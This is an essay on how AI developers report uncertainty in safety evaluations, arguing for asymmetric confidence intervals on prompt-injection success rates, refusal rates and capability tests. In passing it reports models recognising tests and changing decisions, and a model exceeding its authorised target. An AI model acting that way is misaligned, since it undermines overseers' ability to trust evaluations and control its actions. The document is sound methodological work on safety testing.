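The intervals for attempts are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if every attempt were independent. The intervals for scenarios instead estimate how often an attacker who can keep trying gets through at least once.

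Anthropic sometimes expresses the uncertainty in words. In the computer-use test, two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, and Anthropic writes that the difference is "not distinguishable from noise at these low absolute rates". Fisher's test supports this (p = 0.45), even before adjusting for repeated attempts at the same scenario.

A claim that two rates are the same also needs an interval. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers flags a request to Fable 5.1, the system falls back to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. In a benchmark from Gray Swan, one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs with a fallback, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs without one. Anthropic concludes that fallbacks don't make the system less robust on this benchmark. But only five attacks succeeded, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that involved a fallback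 extends to 71.6%. Allowing for the different numbers of runs, the success rate with fallbacks could be about eight times the rate without them.

In the coding test, attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that the fallback model answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

Other tables give only a percentage, with the sample size in the text. To test whether Mythos 5.1 refuses to help with malicious coding, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. If all 610 runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be 87.7% to 92.4%. If the ten runs of each prompt always agreed, there would be only 61 independent trials, and the interval would be 80.4% to 95.5%. Anthropic must have the results for each prompt, so it could calculate where the right interval lies between these extremes.

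### Dangerous capabilities

Missing intervals also affect claims that a model has become more dangerous. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a model tries to find and exploit flaws in open-source software from about 830 starting points. Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a step up from both models.

Only the difference from Opus 5 is statistically significant. Fisher's test gives p = 0.007 for 17 successes against 4, but p = 0.58 for 17 against 13. Pairing the results by target couldn't make the second difference significant. Even if Mythos 5.1 succeeded on all 13 targets where the older model did, plus four more, McNemar's test would give p = 0.125.

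Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The text gives neither the number of runs nor an interval, so a reader can't judge whether the 0.81 would stay above the threshold if the test were repeated. This uncertainty had little practical effect, because Anthropic already applies the protections for that level of capability.

For two other biological tests, Anthropic names both a confidence level and a method, a "bootstrap 95% CI". One tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. All the models scored the maximum on two of its five criteria. If every run met those two criteria, the bootstrap interval for each criterion would have zero width.

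The card for the next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, quotes a result from an exercise in which biologists worked with Mythos 5.2 on a difficult problem. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. The Wilson interval for 13 of 16 is 57.0% to 93.4%, and it should be wider if teammates influenced each other. Mowshowitz asks what result would have been high enough to trigger Anthropic's next biological threshold. An interval can't help decide whether a result meets the threshold until the developer states the threshold as a number.

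Some of the intervals missing from these cards could be symmetric. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the share of test transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 appeared to recognise a test and change a decision because of it. The share was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A symmetric interval works well for rates like these. The sample size is the important number, because a seven-point difference is significant only with about 370 or more independent transcripts for each model.

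### Zero without a sample size

A headline result can leave out both the counts and the interval. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases beside these figures.

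Even a small test could establish that the new model is better, because 5 of 10 for the old model against 0 of 10 for the new one gives p = 0.03. But the highest plausible rate for the new model depends on the number of trials. The Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 16.8% for 0 of 20 and at 0.4% for 0 of 1,000.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is a sensible warning about situations the test didn't include, but readers would still need a sample size to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in the situations it did include.

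Outside testers also summarise results without giving the number of trials. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a test of evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that "refused every request on the task". The opening summary doesn't show whether "every" means 10 requests or 1,000, though SecureBio refers readers to a separate technical report for its full results.

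Confidence intervals cannot capture some kinds of uncertainty. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, an assessment under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, describes its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are lacking. More trials would narrow the interval around a model's success rate on a test but would leave most of that uncertainty.

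### What the software prints

Many error bars come from software defaults. The standard scorers in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, report accuracy and a standard error based on the central limit theorem. When a test has no successes, that standard error is zero, and so is the bootstrap standard error that Inspect also offers. Inspect's logs keep the score for each test item, so an evaluator can recover the counts and compute a better interval.

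METR's time-horizon intervals, by contrast, are asymmetric. METR computes them with a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs. This works because METR fits one curve to many tasks, some of which the model completes and some of which it fails. Asymmetric intervals are already normal for this measure, and readers seem able to interpret them.

### What the standards ask for

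The STREAM reporting standard, published in August 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a measure of uncertainty and its confidence level. Following it would improve the reporting of many of the results above, but a zero-width Wald or bootstrap interval labelled "95%" would still meet this requirement. To exclude such intervals, a standard would also have to require a suitable method, or at least a condition such as a non-zero upper limit after zero successes.

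The US government's work covers more subjects but is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, drafted AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that invited comments until 31 March 2026, says that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Researchers at Princeton University responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presents their findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST's AI 800-3 provides detailed statistical methods and distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar new ones.

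International guidance leaves out much of safety testing. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations in July. It does not cover interpreting results, tests in which someone tries to break safeguards, automated refusal tests, or evaluations of AI agents. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agent evaluations, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and a METR protocol for more.

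These documents do not require intervals for the rates that most need asymmetric ones. A prompt-injection test of a browser agent is outside STREAM's subject and, for two reasons, outside the scope of the NAAIMES document. AI 800-2 is voluntary, so a developer can publish "0%" for such a test, with no interval, without violating any of the three.

### A model table row

The row below reports the browser test of Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, using Anthropic's counts.

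| Test | k | n | Observed rate | Interval | Level | Method | Unit of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser prompt injection, auto mode | 0 | 110 | 0% | 0% to 3.3% | 95%, two-sided | Clopper-Pearson | Environment; a success means that at least one of 10 attempts worked |

The last column matters as much as the method because it gives the unit counted, so readers can see which rate the interval describes. A tester who counted attempts instead of environments would report an upper end of 0.3%.

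A tester who prefers another interval can change the method and the numbers without changing the layout. If a judge labels the results, the row or its caption should also identify the judge. Here a program checked whether each attack worked.

### Objections to changing the format

Two endpoints are almost as easy to read as the familiar plus-or-minus form. "99.67% (98.1–99.9)" is only two characters longer than "99.67% (± 0.66%)", and it doesn't imply that a rate could exceed 100%. A standard error is convenient for comparing models, but readers who want one can calculate it from k and n. Reports can keep symmetric bars where they work, such as for a rate of 60% on several hundred independent prompts.

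Changing the software to report asymmetric intervals takes some effort, especially if a laboratory has built its reporting around standard errors. The calculation is a single SciPy call, and evaluators can add it to Inspect as a custom metric. Finding the right sample size is harder when a test repeats each prompt, but that is no reason to keep symmetric bars, since they also depend on it.

The objection about clutter is stronger. Anthropic's prompt-injection tables already have four columns of results, with separate rows for tests with and without extended thinking, and adding six more items to every cell would make them unreadable. But most of those items are the same throughout a table, so the caption can give the level, method and unit. Each cell then needs only the count and the interval, such as "2/14 (4–40%)". A full table of counts can go in an appendix or a data file.

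Comparability with older reports is a weak reason to keep the old format, because the tests change more than the format would. In Anthropic's previous card, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.56% in coding environments with thinking on and no safeguards, with successes in 13 of 40 scenarios. In the September card, the same model has a rate of 2.68%, with successes in 27 of 40. The new test includes fallbacks, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response. A sampling interval around the first result could not have accounted for that change in the test.

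When Anthropic revised its software for a virology test with images, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the company may update its published model cards with new evaluations.

Anthropic handles such changes by retesting older models and noting that their results differ from earlier cards. The same approach would work for intervals, since a laboratory that still has the old counts can recalculate every interval with the new method and print the results for old and new models side by side.
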